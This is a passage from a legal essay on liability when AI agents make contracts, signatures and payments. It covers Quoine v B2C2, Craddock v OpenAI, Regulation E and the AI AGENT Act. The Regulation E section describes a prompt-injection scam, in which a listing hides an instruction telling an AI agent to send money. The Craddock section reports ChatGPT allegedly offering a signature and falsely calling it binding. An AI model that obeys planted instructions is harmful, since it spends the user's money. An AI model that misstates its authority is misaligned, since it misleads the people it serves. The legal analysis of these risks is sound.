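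The rules on mistake were harder to apply because they depend on what the other party knew, and B2C2's software had no knowledge and nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about one of its terms and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

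Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange that night. The majority called this "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen not to deal that way. Because B2C2's program did only what Boonen had programmed it to do, the majority looked instead at what he knew from the time he wrote it until the contracts were formed. They included the later period to cover anyone who discovers a counterparty's mistake and leaves a program running to profit from it.

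Two academics, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about someone else's future mistake. The majority answered that a programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his deep price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that.

The trial judge had found that Boonen had not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever trade at 10, and he had not considered that customers might trade with borrowed money. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They gave his e-mail no weight as evidence of earlier knowledge because he sent it after the contracts had formed.

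The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs had produced the prices they were designed to produce. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the contracts, not their terms. Quoine had therefore broken its agreement with B2C2. The trial judge left the amount of damages for a later stage and refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because its value had risen so much that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

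Jonathan Mance, one of the court's international judges, dissented. He would have set the trades aside in equity, based on what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. He thought it was obvious that something had gone wrong, and Boonen's e-mail showed that it had been obvious to Boonen too. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by every glaring malfunction. He saw little risk that reversing the trades would harm outsiders. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, but nobody argued that this prevented a reversal, and a court could always refuse one to protect an innocent buyer.

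The majority answered that this would let a court review a price that the parties had chosen not to review themselves. That argument is strong against Quoine, which wrote the platform's terms, caused the failure, and could have put a right to cancel into the contract. Mance was more persuasive about mistake in general. Under the majority's test, a programmer who can think of one honest reason why somebody might accept an absurd price may keep the profit when the real reason is a breakdown. Mance also pointed out that the same problem would arise if a mouse had eaten through Quoine's cable and nobody was at fault.

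### A programmer's mind and a learned model

The majority could consider what Boonen knew because he had chosen the price. He had typed in the number 10 and could testify about why. The court stressed that his program was "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and that it could not develop its own responses. These two features normally go together in a hand-written program, but a learned model can have the first without the second. If its developer removes the element of chance, it may give the same answer to the same question every time, even though no human chose that answer.

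Suppose a hotel accidentally lists a $900 suite at $9, and an AI travel agent books it for a fortnight. The engineers who trained the underlying model never thought about this hotel. The travel company wrote general instructions and connected the model to a payment system, and the customer asked for something nice and cheap. None of them saw the price before the booking went through. A human customer who noticed the error and booked anyway would probably lose the suite under the ordinary rule on mistake. When the AI agent makes the booking, nobody has the knowledge that the majority's test requires, so the hotel may have to honour the price. Low and Mik had warned against this result, in which trading through an algorithm makes a party immune to the doctrine.

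Before booking, the model might even have written that the price looked like an error. The majority's test does not obviously cover that text, because it is not the state of mind of any programmer or user. A court could try to extend *Bockhorst* by treating the travel company as knowing what its own systems recorded. But in *Bockhorst* living employees had the knowledge, so applying the case to a log that no one had read would be a substantial step.

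The majority's test can still be useful for learned models, because it also covers what the person running the program knows, up to the moment of the contract. If the travel company learns from complaints that its agent regularly takes advantage of pricing errors, and leaves it running because customers like the bargains, a court could find that the company had the necessary knowledge. That knowledge would come from observing how the agent behaves, whereas the court in *Quoine* looked for knowledge of what a programmer had written. It would be harder to prove against a company that had never checked what its agent was doing.

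Under Mance's test, a court does not need to look for a programmer. A reasonable person who knew about the $9 suite would see a mistake whether a fixed rule or a learned model had made the booking. The drawback is that the court judges parties by knowledge they did not have when the contract formed. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines whose mental state matters in Singapore when a party contracts through such a system and no human is involved at the time.

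### The UNCITRAL model law

The newer Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals with learned models directly. It covers any computer system that can act without a natural person reviewing or intervening, whether the system operates "in a deterministic or non-deterministic manner". The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. As a model law, it is a template and binds nobody until a legislature enacts it.

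Article 7 provides the attribution rule that E-SIGN lacks. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who "uses the system for that purpose", and that person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. Under this rule, the order for 100 cases of oat milk is attributed to the café. The wording is less clear when applied to Quoine's platform, which bought ether on behalf of Pulsar and Tomita. A court could find that they were using the system to trade, or that Quoine was using it to protect its loans.

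Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Unlike section 10(2) of UETA, this protection extends to companies and to errors that the software makes by itself. UNCITRAL put the article in brackets as an option for states that want a specific rule on unexpected actions, and parties can agree to exclude it.

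Much of the café's case would depend on how often AI agents make this kind of mistake. If everyone knows that they sometimes add a zero, the owner can hardly argue that the order was impossible to foresee. That common knowledge also makes it easier to argue that the wholesaler should have suspected a mistake, but the owner needs to satisfy both conditions.

Applying Article 8 to the facts of *Quoine* raises the issue on which the judges disagreed. Pulsar and Tomita could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 could "reasonably be expected to have known" this depends on whose knowledge counts as the knowledge of a company that trades by software, and at what time. The article specifies neither. B2C2 had only a program at work at midnight, but it had Boonen at 6:15 a.m. The phrase is closer to Mance's reasonable trader than to the majority's programmer,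 but a legislature that wants to avoid repeating the argument should specify the person and the time when it enacts the article.

Under Article 10, a party that breaks a legal rule also cannot escape the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise. The model law leaves other rules on the design and use of these systems in place, so it does not settle what a developer owes a customer whose agent went wrong.

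UNCITRAL's earlier work suggests how widely a model law can be adopted. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted its model law on electronic commerce, which was also one of the sources for UETA. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025) is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal, the Commonwealth model law covers automated contracting, among other subjects, and replaces a Commonwealth model from 2002.

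The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for law reform, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) has since set out draft terms for businesses, which the institute had not approved as of the May 2026 version. Two companies could write terms like these into a supply agreement without waiting for legislation, and under Article 7 of the model law, an attribution procedure they had agreed on would take priority. The café owner, who clicks through the wholesaler's standard terms, is unlikely to be able to negotiate such a procedure.

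## Craddock v. OpenAI and whether a chatbot can sign

Most contracts need no signature, so a company can owe money on an order that nobody there has read. Software cannot supply a signature as easily, because American law counts a mark as a signature only if a person intended it as one. In July 2026 a business owner asked a federal court in California to hold OpenAI to a contract that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had supposedly signed.

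No court has tested the allegations in *Craddock v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, a complaint filed in the Northern District of California on July 7. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), the plaintiff owns a bridal design business and bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 for help with strategy and documents. She says that ChatGPT drafted incomplete or inconsistent confidentiality agreements, and that she sent them to manufacturers believing they protected her better than they did.

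She says that one night that July she used ChatGPT from midnight until 5 a.m., questioned its truthfulness, and then asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. ChatGPT allegedly produced what it presented as an electronic signature, along with a statement that the signature was binding under the E-SIGN Act.

She claims that OpenAI is bound by that contract and broke it. She also alleges failure to warn, negligent and intentional misrepresentation, and violations of California and Colorado consumer protection law. The case went to Magistrate Judge Alex G. Tse in San Francisco, and no reported ruling has followed.

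### Whose signature it could be

E-SIGN stops courts from rejecting a signature or contract merely because it is electronic. It does not make a promise binding, and as Proskauer points out, it has no rules on how to form an agreement. ChatGPT's alleged statement about the Act would have been misleading even if a human had typed the signature.

Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, almost any electronic mark can be a signature, including a name typed at the end of a chat, if it is "executed or adopted by a person with the intent to sign the record". As in UETA, "person" includes companies as well as human beings, but ChatGPT is neither, because it is a product that a company sells.

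OpenAI has made a similar argument in another case, in Illinois, which was still pending in October 2026. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes how Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim and then allegedly used ChatGPT to try to reopen it, producing more than 60 court filings. The insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement and practising law without a licence. OpenAI responded in a filing, quoted by RTÉ, that "ChatGPT is not a person", and argued that the chatbot cannot have the knowledge or intent that the interference claim requires.

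Nippon cites legal scholars who found that AI agents behave in ways the law usually associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy without human correction. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. A court need not settle this argument to decide whether a chatbot can sign, because E-SIGN requires the intent of a person, so a chatbot would not be a signer even if it intended to sign.

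Craddock therefore needs to show that the signature was OpenAI's. OpenAI OpCo is a limited liability company, so it is a "person" that can sign, including by machine. An insurer that programs its website to put the company's name on every policy it sells intends those signatures, even though no employee sees them. Nippon argues similarly in Illinois that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model.

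But OpenAI built ChatGPT to write whatever its customers ask for, which is very different from setting up a machine to sign OpenAI's contracts. New York's highest court faced a simpler version of this problem in *Parma Tile v. Estate of Short* (1996). A construction company had faxed an unsigned guarantee of payment for some tile, and its fax machine printed the company's name at the top of every page. The court held that the printed name was not a signature, because programming the machine to identify the sender did not show that the company meant to authenticate that particular document.

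Craddock's best answer is that only OpenAI could keep these promises. Whether ChatGPT tells the truth depends largely on how OpenAI trains and runs it, and whether her information stays confidential depends on what OpenAI does with her chats. Unlike in her dealings with the manufacturers, she had not asked for a draft to use with somebody else. These facts make OpenAI the natural party to such promises, but they do not show that it meant to make them.

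The word "adopted" could matter more to the café owner whose AI agent typed the owner's name on a wholesaler's credit form. The owner was asleep and executed nothing. The wholesaler would have to show that, in telling the agent to keep the kitchen stocked, the owner intended to sign whatever forms the shopping required. That is easier to believe of a delivery note than of a credit application. If the owner found the form the next morning and took the oat milk on credit anyway, the wholesaler could argue that the owner had adopted the signature.

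### Whether ChatGPT had authority

Craddock could also argue that OpenAI gave ChatGPT authority to make promises on its behalf. Strictly speaking, a program cannot be a legal agent, but McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) draws an analogy with apparent authority. The more a company presents its chatbot as an official way to deal with the company, the more likely a court is to let the chatbot bind it.

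*The Bot Gave Away the Store* considers the same question for a business whose chatbot issued a discount code without authority. A customer put the code in the comments on a large order and paid a deposit, but the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The customer had a decent argument, because businesses do offer discounts and this one had put the chatbot there to serve customers. Air Canada had likewise put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares, and it had to compensate a passenger for the chatbot's wrong advice. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but that does not amount to telling subscribers that it can negotiate the terms of their subscriptions.

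ChatGPT's own statement that its signature was binding does not establish apparent authority, which has to trace back to the principal. To connect the statement to OpenAI, the complaint alleges that OpenAI "intentionally created the conditions" in which ChatGPT appeared to communicate "authoritatively in the first person". OpenAI certainly has more control over ChatGPT's manner than an employer has over a clerk's, but that is true of everything ChatGPT writes. If writing confidently in the first person were enough to create apparent authority, a customer could ask ChatGPT for a contract giving away OpenAI's offices and then try to enforce it.

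OpenAI can also rely on its terms, although the current version took effect months after the conversation and the earlier wording may differ. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) warn that output may be incorrect and may not represent OpenAI's views. This makes it hard to find that the chatbot had actual authority, and weakens any claim that a customer reasonably believed it did. The terms also give customers ownership of the output and make them responsible for it, so OpenAI could argue that Craddock herself used the chatbot to write both sides of a contract.

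The terms include an "entire agreement" clause, which replaces "any prior or contemporaneous agreements". A promise made in July 2025 would have come after the terms Craddock accepted when she subscribed, so the clause in those terms might not cover it. But if she accepted the January 2026 terms by continuing to use ChatGPT, the promise was by then a prior agreement, and the clause may have cancelled it.

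Hoffman, a law professor, discusses a theory he attributes to Toomey that could avoid the problem of the chatbot's intent. Under this theory, two people agree to be bound by whatever a language model produces, and a court enforces their agreement rather than one made by the model. Hoffman objects that not every real case has that structure. Craddock and OpenAI, for example, had an agreement, but nothing reported about it suggests that they had agreed to be bound by ChatGPT's output.

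OpenAI has the better argument on the contract. Craddock's misrepresentation claims look more promising because they do not depend on a valid signature. She has to show that OpenAI is responsible for a false statement and that she reasonably relied on it. OpenAI's argument that the signature was worthless supports her claim that ChatGPT described it falsely. She would still have to explain why she relied on ChatGPT's word after spending the night questioning its truthfulness.

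A judge may never decide these questions, because OpenAI's current terms send disputes to arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms. The terms also cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, as far as the law allows. If similar terms bind Craddock, an arbitrator could decide whether ChatGPT signed anything, and that decision would not bind a court in later cases.

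### Rules that require a human signer

Craddock can argue that OpenAI signed, but only because E-SIGN lets a company be a signer. Several other rules are narrower. Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's regulations applies to electronic records that its rules require, such as a drug maker's manufacturing records. It defines an electronic signature as one that "an individual" executes, adopts or authorises as the equivalent of a handwritten signature. The regulations also say that only the signature's genuine owner may use it, which suggests that "authorises" does not let a manager have software sign. The signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

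The European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 distinguishes people from companies more clearly. Only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company uses an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it since. A company could therefore let an AI agent seal its purchase orders without implying that a person had signed them. The regulation leaves the validity of contracts to other law, so an order may still bind the company even though nobody signed it.

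The USPTO, which refused to accept Thaler's machine as an inventor, also restricts who can sign its paperwork. A person signing electronically must personally type their name between two forward slashes, as in /Jane Smith/. A patent attorney's assistant cannot type it for the attorney, even with permission, and neither can an AI tool. In April 2024 the agency issued guidance on AI tools, reminding signers that they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into a paper's contents, and trusting the tool to be accurate does not count as one.

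Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures that bring important information to their attention. Securities regulations forbid them to have someone else sign under a power of attorney.

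Rules like these settle in advance which human being vouches for a document, or which two in the case of Sarbanes-Oxley. If the document is false, an investigator can start with the signer without first working out whether a programmer, an operator or another department caused the error. The signer also has a reason to check the document before anything goes wrong, and some rules require a signer with the training to check it. Kalish recounts an 1841 Illinois case, *Robb v. Smith*, in which the state's supreme court rejected a legal brief because the plaintiff's unlicensed agent had signed it. The judges explained that the licensing law protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

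Concentrating responsibility on the signer can also let others escape it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a rule penalising "the person who signed" a baseless filing applied to the individual lawyer and not the law firm, because it imposed a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A 1993 amendment made firms share responsibility in most cases. A company that assigns one employee to sign for its AI agents would likewise benefit from a narrow reading.

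### Signing what nobody has read

All these rules can establish that a human signed a document, but they are much worse at ensuring that the human read it. Suppose an AI agent at a drug factory reviews 200 batch records overnight and recommends approving them all. The quality manager arrives at eight, enters a password 200 times and finishes at noon. The manager has spent an average of 72 seconds on each record, and every one now carries a human name and the word "approved". The manager is responsible for any contaminated batch among them, but the signature gives patients little protection.

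The date and time on each record would help an investigator show what happened, but they might not help the manager, who may have had no realistic way to read 200 records in a morning. Hoffman imagines a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend. A person approving them around the clock would have about fourteen seconds for each. Even when there is time, Proskauer expects people to start approving an AI tool's transactions without checking them carefully once they are used to it.

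Whether it matters that someone signed a document without reading it depends on what the signature is for. A person who signs a contract without reading it is usually bound anyway, so the other party loses nothing. But a certification is valuable because the signer has checked the document. An officer who certifies a report after reading only an AI-generated summary has arguably made a false statement, because the first line of the certification says that the officer reviewed the report.

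Reading a filing before signing it may not be enough either. Federal rules require people without lawyers to sign their own court filings, so Dela Torre had to vouch for the ones that ChatGPT allegedly wrote. Nippon, which has sued OpenAI, says they included a fabricated citation. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18 per cent of filings by people representing themselves. Many of those people could read every word and still not recognise a bad legal argument, and few could pay the other side's costs.

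Sarbanes-Oxley deals with part of this problem by making officers answer for the company's controls as well as for the report. A chief executive cannot check every invoice but can find out whether anyone tests the software that processes them. The same approach would suit AI agents that prepare accounts, provided that someone does the testing. The criminal penalty for a false certification, in section 906, applies only to an officer who knows that the report does not comply. If an AI agent overstates the company's revenue and neither officer notices, the penalty applies to neither of them, even though both signed.

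## Regulation E and payments made by an AI agent

Most payments need no signature. A bank moves the money when it receives the right card number or password, and often cannot tell who supplied it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Congress passed in 1978 when such payments were new, limits how much customers lose when someone else gets into their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation E.

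The limit covers only an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines this as a transfer that "a person other than the consumer" initiates without "actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. If the consumer gave that person the "access device", meaning a card, code or other way into the account, the limit does not cover that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank that those transfers are no longer authorised.

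Regulation E defines a "person" as "a natural person or an organization" and gives examples such as corporations, trusts and government agencies. An AI agent is neither, but the company that provides it is an organisation. Unusually, "person" here describes the wrongdoer rather than the customer the rule protects. A customer who cannot show that another person was behind the transfer therefore gets no refund under this rule.

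The café owner cannot use the rule if the money for the oat milk came from the café's business account. Regulation E defines a consumer as a natural person and covers only accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

### A $150 bicycle for $1,500

Suppose a mother asks a shopping agent to buy her son a second-hand bicycle for up to $200, and gives it her debit card details. The agent finds one for $150, misplaces the decimal point and sends $1,500. The seller keeps the money and vanishes without handing over the bicycle. UETA's error rule and the law of mistake govern whether she can cancel the purchase, but she can't find the seller, so she asks her bank for a refund.

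If the agent is only a tool, she initiated the transfer herself by using it. She loses the whole $1,500 despite her $200 limit, because authority matters under Regulation E only when somebody else initiated the transfer. Arguing that nobody initiated it would not help, since the definition requires a person who did. Regulation E also requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer, but her bank sent exactly the amount requested.

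Her claim is stronger if the "person" is the company that provides the agent. That company is not the consumer, it had no actual authority to send $1,500, and she received nothing for the money. But she gave it her card details, so the exception applies. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, addresses a customer who lets a family member or co-worker use a card and then finds that this person has exceeded their authority. The customer is "fully liable" until the bank is notified that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. If the commentary applies equally to a software company, she again loses $1,500.

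The two readings lead to different results once the customer tells the bank to stop accepting transfers from the agent. Suppose she does so on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent sends another $1,500. If the provider is the "person", her notice ended the exception and the bank bears the second loss. If the agent is a tool, the second transfer is still technically her own, and Regulation E does not protect her despite her notice. That is a good reason for a court to hesitate before treating every transfer by an agent as the customer's own.

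How the agent gets into the account could also matter. If the bank issues a payment code that works only for the agent, the code may not be an access device, which Regulation E defines as something "that may be used by the consumer" to make transfers. If it is not, the exception would not apply, and a customer who persuaded a court that the provider was the "person" could recover the money. The bank would reply that the customer set up the arrangement and should bear its risks. That is a fair policy argument, but it has less support in the text.

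The customer's position is even stronger if the bank supplied the agent. The definition of "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" excludes transfers initiated by the bank or its employees, but the commentary explains that a consumer is not liable for an employee's erroneous transfer. Although an AI agent is not an employee, it would be odd to hold the customer liable for a mistake by the bank's software when she would owe nothing for the same mistake by a bank clerk.

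### When a fraudster manipulates the agent

Suppose the bicycle never existed. A fraudster posted the listing and hid in it an instruction for any AI agent reading the page to send $1,500. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models sometimes fail to distinguish their user's instructions from other text. The fraudster is certainly a person, had no authority, and never received the card details from the customer.

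If the fraudster initiated the transfer, the limits in the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* (2011) apply. They depend on how quickly the customer reports the loss or theft of her card details. If she learns of it on Monday and tells the bank by the end of Wednesday, two business days later, she loses $50 and the bank bears the other $1,450.

If she waits longer, her maximum rises to $500, but only because of later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. For example, if the fraudster takes another $1,500 on Thursday and she calls the bank on Friday, she bears $500 of the $3,000. A customer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it can face unlimited liability for transfers made after those 60 days, if the bank shows that a timely report would have stopped them. Reporting late does not by itself make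 the first $1,500 her loss. If the fraudster took the money without using an access device, the $50 and $500 tiers do not apply, so she owes nothing if she reports it within the 60 days.

Regulation E does not define "initiated", so it is unclear whether the fraudster who wrote the web page initiated the payment that the agent sent. If the fraudster tricks the agent into revealing the card number and then uses it, the customer has a strong claim, because the commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised when somebody obtained the access device through fraud. ICBA (2021), a trade association of community banks, reported that the CFPB has also published answers that treat a fraudster's transfers as unauthorised when the fraudster tricked the customer into giving up account information.

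If a scammer deceives an AI agent into making a payment itself, the bank will compare the case to that of a customer who falls for a scam and sends the money herself. Regulation E generally does not protect that customer, because she initiated the transfer. The agent's user can best respond by citing another part of the commentary, which treats a cash machine withdrawal as unauthorised if a robber forces the customer to make it, even though the customer pressed the buttons. But that part mentions only force, so the comparison with a deceived agent is reasonable but not decisive.

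If the dispute reaches court, the Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorised, which can be difficult. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an AI shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The agent's provider may have a log showing the $200 limit and the hidden instruction, but neither the customer nor the bank necessarily has access to it.

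### Paying by credit card

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, covers credit cards. It defines unauthorised use as use by "a person, other than the cardholder" who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", where the cardholder receives no benefit from the use. "Person" has the same basic meaning as in Regulation E, so a court that treats the agent as the mother's tool would again leave her with the $1,500 charge.

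If the provider counts as the "person", the wording on authority is worse for the consumer, because a merchant who receives working card details from her chosen agent may reasonably believe that she approved the purchase. Regulation Z's text has no exception for access devices, but under its commentary the result is much the same when someone exceeds the authority a cardholder gave them.

A fraud victim is better protected with a credit card. The maximum loss from unauthorised use is $50, and reporting late does not raise it to $500 or remove the limit. The commentary also covers a person who initiated a transaction through fraud without obtaining the card, which fits prompt injection better than the wording of Regulation E does. The $50 limit generally extends to business credit cards, so the café owner benefits too.

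Credit card holders can also dispute charges on grounds other than lack of authority. Regulation Z counts a charge for goods that never arrived as a billing error, so the mother could ask the card issuer to remove the $1,500 charge, whoever initiated it. She would have more trouble disputing the charge if the agent had bought a working $1,500 bicycle and the seller had delivered it as agreed.

### What banks and regulators have said

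No official reading of Regulation E addresses AI agents. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretive rule on how the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to new digital payment mechanisms, but withdrew it that May.

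In its paper, the Consumer Bankers Association applies the access device exception by analogy and concludes that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". It does not call for immediate legislation and suggests that private rules for developers, merchants and banks might be enough. Consumer groups, including the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, attended the symposium that led to the paper. The organisers did not attribute remarks to participants, so the paper does not show what those groups think about the exception.

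Lande (2026), a lawyer writing for the firm Dickinson Bradshaw, has the opposite concern, that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Both could be right. Banks have a good defence when an agent simply overspends, but they may have to refund customers whose agents leak card numbers to criminals. They also have to investigate disputed transfers even when the customer turns out to be wrong.

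Card networks promise cardholders more than federal law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major networks have all chosen to free cardholders from liability for unauthorised transactions and to give them further rights to reverse a charge. In the fraud example, this would save the mother her $50. It would not necessarily help with the misplaced decimal point, because the liability waiver covers only unauthorised transactions. An agent looking for lower fees might also send the money through a newer system that offers less protection, such as one based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value).

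Some banks are acting before there is an official answer. In November 2026, The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* reported that major US banks were changing their terms to make customers fully liable when AI assistants send money incorrectly. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) described similar warnings. Other banks are keeping agents out altogether, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

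Customers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a bank cannot use its terms to charge a customer for a transfer that the Act treats as unauthorised. When the agent itself makes a mistake, though, the Act may already allow the bank to charge the customer, even without such terms. The terms can still discourage customers from complaining, and because the bank makes the first decision on a refund, its interpretation stands unless the customer challenges it.

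*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining banks' policies on AI agents. A day later, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) described the state's inquiry into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. That inquiry could change the banks' terms without settling what "person" means in Regulation E.

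At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes sense for the misplaced decimal point, because the provider can test its software and add a spending check, while the bank did not know about the $200 limit. But Regulation E mainly divides losses between customers and the institutions that hold their accounts. It covers a provider only in limited cases, such as when the provider issues an access device and agrees to supply transfer services. Otherwise the customer has to sue under contract law or another law, and many providers' terms disclaim responsibility. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may find it unconscionable to put all the responsibility on users.

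### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, to require large online platforms to let people use AI agents of their choice. The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, and its definition of an online provider includes personal finance services. The user must expressly authorise the agent in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

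An agent could not manage a user's financial accounts in ways inconsistent with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to keep real-time records and give them to the user on request. Contracts and terms of service could not waive these duties. The records would make it much easier for the mother with the $200 limit to show what she had authorised.

They would not establish who owes her $1,500. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill does not address when an agent can bind its user under payment law, or how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share losses from unauthorised conduct. The list of cited statutes in the U.S. Senate's record of the introduced bill includes neither the Electronic Fund Transfer Act nor the Truth in Lending Act.

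The draft also has an attribution problem, because it places the duties on the "custodial user agent", which it defines as software. The provider must take reasonable measures to make the software comply, but for enforcement purposes the agent's violations count as the provider's only if there is a "pattern or practice" of them. A single misplaced decimal point would breach the agent's duty without necessarily breaching the provider's. People who run an agent for themselves count as its provider, so they would be responsible for supervising their own software.

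The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties and take complaints from users, but the draft bill does not give users a right to sue for the money they lost. Banks might also cite the bill in their favour, because it calls the agent the user's "authorized representative". That term makes an agent that overspends look more like the family member in the CFPB's commentary, whose excess spending the customer has to cover.

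A revocation could help the customer more than the original limit. The draft requires a way to promptly tell the platform about a revocation, and if the platform is her bank, that message could serve as the notice that ends the access device exception. Telling the bank in advance about a $200 limit may not have the same effect, because Regulation E refers to notice that a person's transfers are "no longer authorized", and transfers above the limit were never authorized.

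The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have the Federal Trade Commission write detailed rules in coordination with the CFPB and two banking regulators, and the agencies could use that process to address Regulation E. The bill would also create a working group to propose ways to prevent harm when AI agents act through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake", but it mentions harm only to businesses and the government, not to consumers.

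## Janus and the question of who speaks, advises or intends in securities law

An AI agent that works for a listed company or a trading firm can cost strangers money, because investors act on what companies publish and on the orders they see in the market. Those investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule applies to "any person", and a violation requires scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in many courts, severe recklessness.

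In the Exchange Act, "person" means a natural person, a company, or a government or one of its agencies or subdivisions. "Company" extends to any organised group of persons, incorporated or not. Congress introduced this definition with "means", whereas the Dictionary Act uses "include", so there is even less room to read software into it.

Rule 10b-5 has three parts. Paragraph (a) forbids schemes to defraud. Paragraph (b) forbids making an untrue statement of a material fact, or omitting one that readers need in order not to be misled. Paragraph (c) forbids any act or course of business that operates as a fraud. The SEC can enforce all three. Investors can sue too, although neither the rule nor the statute expressly gives them that right. Courts inferred it, and the Supreme Court has since tried to keep it narrow.

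### The maker of a statement

In *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered who "makes" a statement under SEC Rule 10b-5(b). Janus Capital Group had created a family of mutual funds, which belonged to a separate trust. Its subsidiary, Janus Capital Management, ran the funds and helped prepare their prospectuses. Some of the prospectuses suggested that the managers would curb market timing, a legal trading strategy that exploits delays in valuing a fund and harms its other investors.

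In September 2003, New York's attorney general alleged that the Janus companies had secretly allowed market timing. Investors withdrew money from the funds, which cut the managers' fees, and the parent company's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in under a month. The parent's shareholders sued both companies over the prospectuses.

The plaintiffs lost by five votes to four. The majority held that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including control over its content and whether to release it. Here the maker was the trust, which had its own board and had filed the prospectuses. The majority compared the management company to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech that someone else delivers. It added that when a statement appears under somebody's name, this is ordinarily strong evidence that they made it.

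The federal government had argued that to "make" a statement is to create it, which would have let investors sue whoever supplied the false information. The majority rejected this definition because it would have treated helping someone else make a false statement the same as making one, and only the SEC can sue people for helping.

Justice Breyer warned in dissent that guilty managers might write a false prospectus and fool both the board and the public. The managers would not be the makers of the false statements, the board would not have known they were false, and investors might have nobody to sue. He thought this might have happened at Janus, since the SEC had found that the managers never told the board about the market timing. His example is close to the problem with AI agents, except that it involves guilty people.

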